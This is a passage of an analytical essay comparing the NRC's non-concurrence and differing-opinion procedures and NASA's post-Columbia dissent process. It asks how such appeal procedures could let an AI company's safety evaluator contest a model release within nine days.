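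The NRC's 2014 figures don't include how many opinions changed a decision, which is the most important thing to know about an appeal procedure. Harrison found data in the agency's tracking systems that confirmed complaints about slow cases, but none on the other complaints. The people he interviewed broadly agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer. That is a respectable reason, but an evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous also wants a procedure that can change the decision.

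The nearest substitute is a survey of people who had filed opinions. Nine of the 12 still working at the agency replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award. These results are good, but the agency didn't survey anyone who had left, and people who felt punished were probably more likely to leave.

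Employees who had used non-concurrence were much less happy. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports a survey in which 75% of them said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting. 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had lost a promotion, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. They may have been less happy because non-concurrence holds up a colleague's document just before it goes out, while a differing professional opinion arrives after the work is done. The evaluator's objection, nine days before a release, is more like non-concurrence.

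These percentages come from a small group and record what people believed. The agency's inspector general had looked into such claims in 2010. In several cases the employee's rating fell after the objection, but the inspector general couldn't show that the objection caused the drop, according to an internal study of reprisal in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

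When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released its study of reprisal, it blacked out the percentages for people who had filed objections. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) includes one of the pages without the deletions. Every respondent in the 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum concedes that there may have been only one respondent. He argues that the agency has a "chilled work environment", its own term for nuclear plants where several workers are afraid to speak. The study concluded more cautiously that the data didn't show pervasive reprisal but that there was room for improvement.

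Surveys of the whole staff are more reliable because many more people answered. In 1998, 45% of NRC employees thought it was safe to speak up at the agency, and by 2015 the figure was 77%. In 2015, about 62% said they would be willing to use one of the two procedures. Of the roughly 15% who wouldn't, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. About a third of all staff thought using the procedures harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know. Yet the study found only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years.

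The NRC's culture improved a great deal over 17 years, but many staff still doubted that they could dissent safely. Banning retaliation in the directives didn't remove the doubt, partly because a supervisor can lower someone's rating without giving the real reason. Investigators can sometimes catch this. At another American agency, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) upheld an employee's claim that a performance rating was retaliation for expressing differing scientific opinions, but rejected the same employee's claim about a reassignment.

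### Speed against thoroughness

Harrison collected more than 400 complaints about the two procedures. People who had filed objections mostly worried that the procedures didn't work, while the officials who decided cases mostly worried about how much staff time the procedures took. Harrison called this the biggest challenge of the project. He recommended smaller panels for minor issues, a team of experts to assess each case quickly, and an ombudsman to help people settle disputes informally. He opposed making it harder to file objections.

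The agency adopted several of these ideas, but speed remains a problem. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (October 2025) still recommended faster handling of differing professional opinions and more ways to resolve them without escalation. In one older case, an employee filed an opinion on October 6, 2008, and a memo to the review panel went out on November 4, according to an NRC document list. Officials were still exchanging papers on the appeal in July 2009, according to a later list in NRC (2010).

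### NASA after Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam insulation had hit its left wing during launch. Engineers knew about the strike within a day or so and wanted the wing photographed in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email warning of grave danger and never sent it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command.

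The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. The research lead puts the evaluator in the same position. The evaluator can't prove that a better test would push the score over the threshold without running that test, and the research lead controls the computers it needs.

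The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on any waivers. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now separates the managers who run a project from the specialists in engineering, safety and health who hold technical authority. The specialists have their own funding and their own reporting line up to NASA's administrator. This arrangement goes further than protecting a single risk officer, because engineers at every level have someone outside the project to go to.

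NASA also has a formal "dissenting opinion" process, which lets an engineer who thinks a disagreement is important enough ask higher management for a decision. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and present the dispute together to the next level of both chains of command. If that doesn't settle it, the dispute goes up again, if necessary to the administrator. Writing the document jointly is useful because the research lead would have to acknowledge in writing that the test allowed only a few attempts, which is the fact most likely to be left out of a summary.

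Work can sometimes proceed before a dispute is resolved. Under NASA's rules, a project manager who disagrees with the technical authority can go ahead "at risk" while the dispute is escalated, as long as the next level of technical authority knows.

The best-known test of the new system came before the shuttle Discovery's launch in July 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against flying because of the risk from foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could take shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials accepted this, and the flight was safe. Griffin, who had final responsibility, had heard their objections before deciding. But the two dissenters were among the most senior people at NASA, so their experience is weak evidence of whether a junior engineer would have spoken up.

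There is little evidence on how much engineers use appeal procedures for technical disagreement. Harrison compared the NRC's program with those of other organisations and noted that NASA measured its own only through safety culture survey questions. An agency that doesn't count dissenting opinions can't easily tell whether engineers use the procedure or avoid it.

### Could an appeal finish in nine days?

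The evaluator has at most seven working days. At the NRC, screening a differing professional opinion can take ten working days, and the decision and appeal together could take 227, or about 45 weeks. By then, an AI company that released a major model every 110 days would have released the disputed model and two more. This procedure could improve the company's future tests but couldn't affect the disputed release. The NRC's managers can act sooner if an opinion raises an immediate safety issue, but filing an opinion doesn't automatically stop anything.

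Non-concurrence suits the evaluator better. Suppose the company requires the people who worked on a safety test to agree to the report before anyone signs it. The evaluator refuses on the first day. The research lead has to comment in writing on the second, and the reviewer orders a new test with more attempts and better tools. If the new test takes four days, as in the earlier example, the reviewer can finish the evaluation on the seventh or eighth day. This schedule is tight and requires computing power to be available immediately.

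The choice of reviewer also matters. If the research lead signs the report, the manager one level up would review the objection under the NRC's rule, and that manager may want the release just as much. The company would do better to choose a reviewer outside the research chain.

NASA's procedure could also be quick enough. The evaluator and the research lead might need a day to write their joint statement, and each manager above them might need another day to decide. The dispute would reach the chief executive around the fourth or fifth day. NASA's procedure ends with the administrator, though, so a company would have to add a final step that takes the dispute to the board.

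| Procedure | Finished within nine days? | Who could hold the release meanwhile? | Would directors hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | Possibly, if a new test starts at once | The reviewer, except in rare cases | Only if the release papers go to the board |
| Differing professional opinion | No | Nobody automatically | Possibly, after months |
| NASA's dissenting opinion | Probably | Higher managers, though a project can go ahead at risk | Only if the company adds a step |

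NASA's exception that lets a project go ahead at risk during an appeal would be dangerous at an AI company. If the company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't get them back. It can switch off a model that customers use through its own servers, but it can't undo the help the model has already given to people planning attacks. A company copying NASA's procedure should probably not apply this exception to model releases.

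### What an AI company could adopt

Schuett, Fan and Nguyen, Caputo, and Gomez and colleagues all propose stronger offices, committees or checks for AI companies, but none sets out an appeal procedure for technical disagreements that an ordinary employee could start. Anthropic's process for Risk Reports comes closest, because colleagues' written criticisms go to the directors, but it has no independent panel.

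A workable version might combine parts of the two agencies' procedures. An evaluator could object in writing to a required test, and the research lead would have to agree on a joint statement of the facts with the evaluator within a day. Two or three reviewers from outside the team, one chosen by the evaluator, would have five working days and enough computing power to rerun the test. The release would wait unless the chair of the board's risk committee decided otherwise. The directors would get the joint statement and the reviewers' report whatever the result.

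Any employee could use an appeal to delay a product worth billions of dollars, but the delay would be limited. If reviewers handled all the objections to a release at the same time, a review of five working days would add about a week to a 110-day cycle, or roughly 6%. If evaluators objected while the company was still finishing other work, there might be no delay. An employee could object in bad faith, but a well-chosen panel should be able to reject a weak complaint in a day or two.

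Finding reviewers would be harder, because at a small company most of the people qualified to judge a test may work for the same research lead or have friends on the team. NRC panels can bring in outside experts from places like the national laboratories. An AI company could also use outside evaluators, but it would need to clear them in advance, because nine days is too short to negotiate a confidentiality agreement and arrange secure access.

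Reviewers would also have less guidance to rely on. The panel in the generator case could compare the plant's risk model with the NRC's published guidance, but AI companies have few settled standards for how many attempts a test should allow. The company could write down some standards before anyone disagrees, which would also help the research lead.

### How far the comparison holds

NRC staff have legal protections that most employees of AI companies lack. They can take retaliation claims to the inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that protects government employees. Many belong to a union whose contract bars retaliation for using either procedure. If a large minority of them still thought dissent would harm their careers, staff at an AI company with the same procedure would probably be at least as afraid. Much of their pay may also be in company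 shares, which would give them another reason not to object before a release.

Harrison's comparison included only one company, the drug maker Pfizer. Pfizer had an ombudsman and several ways to raise concerns, but Harrison noted that it focused on "compliance", whereas the NRC's procedures had to be broader. One example is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern of company hotlines.

The largest difference between these agencies and AI companies is competition. The NRC has no rival regulator that could approve a plant first if it takes an extra month over a document. An AI company that waits a month may lose customers to a competitor, so its managers will feel much more pressure from a delay than NRC officials do. NASA is more like an AI company than it looks, since the Columbia investigators found that its managers were under pressure to meet a deadline for building the space station, but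 it was not competing for customers.

A company could reduce this pressure by collecting objections before it promises a release date. In the earlier story about the scaling officer, the chief executive's best argument against a rerun was that customers already knew the date. If the company had asked everyone who worked on the tests for written objections two weeks earlier, and announced the date only after reviewing them, the chief executive could not have made that argument and the evaluator would not have faced a nine-day deadline.
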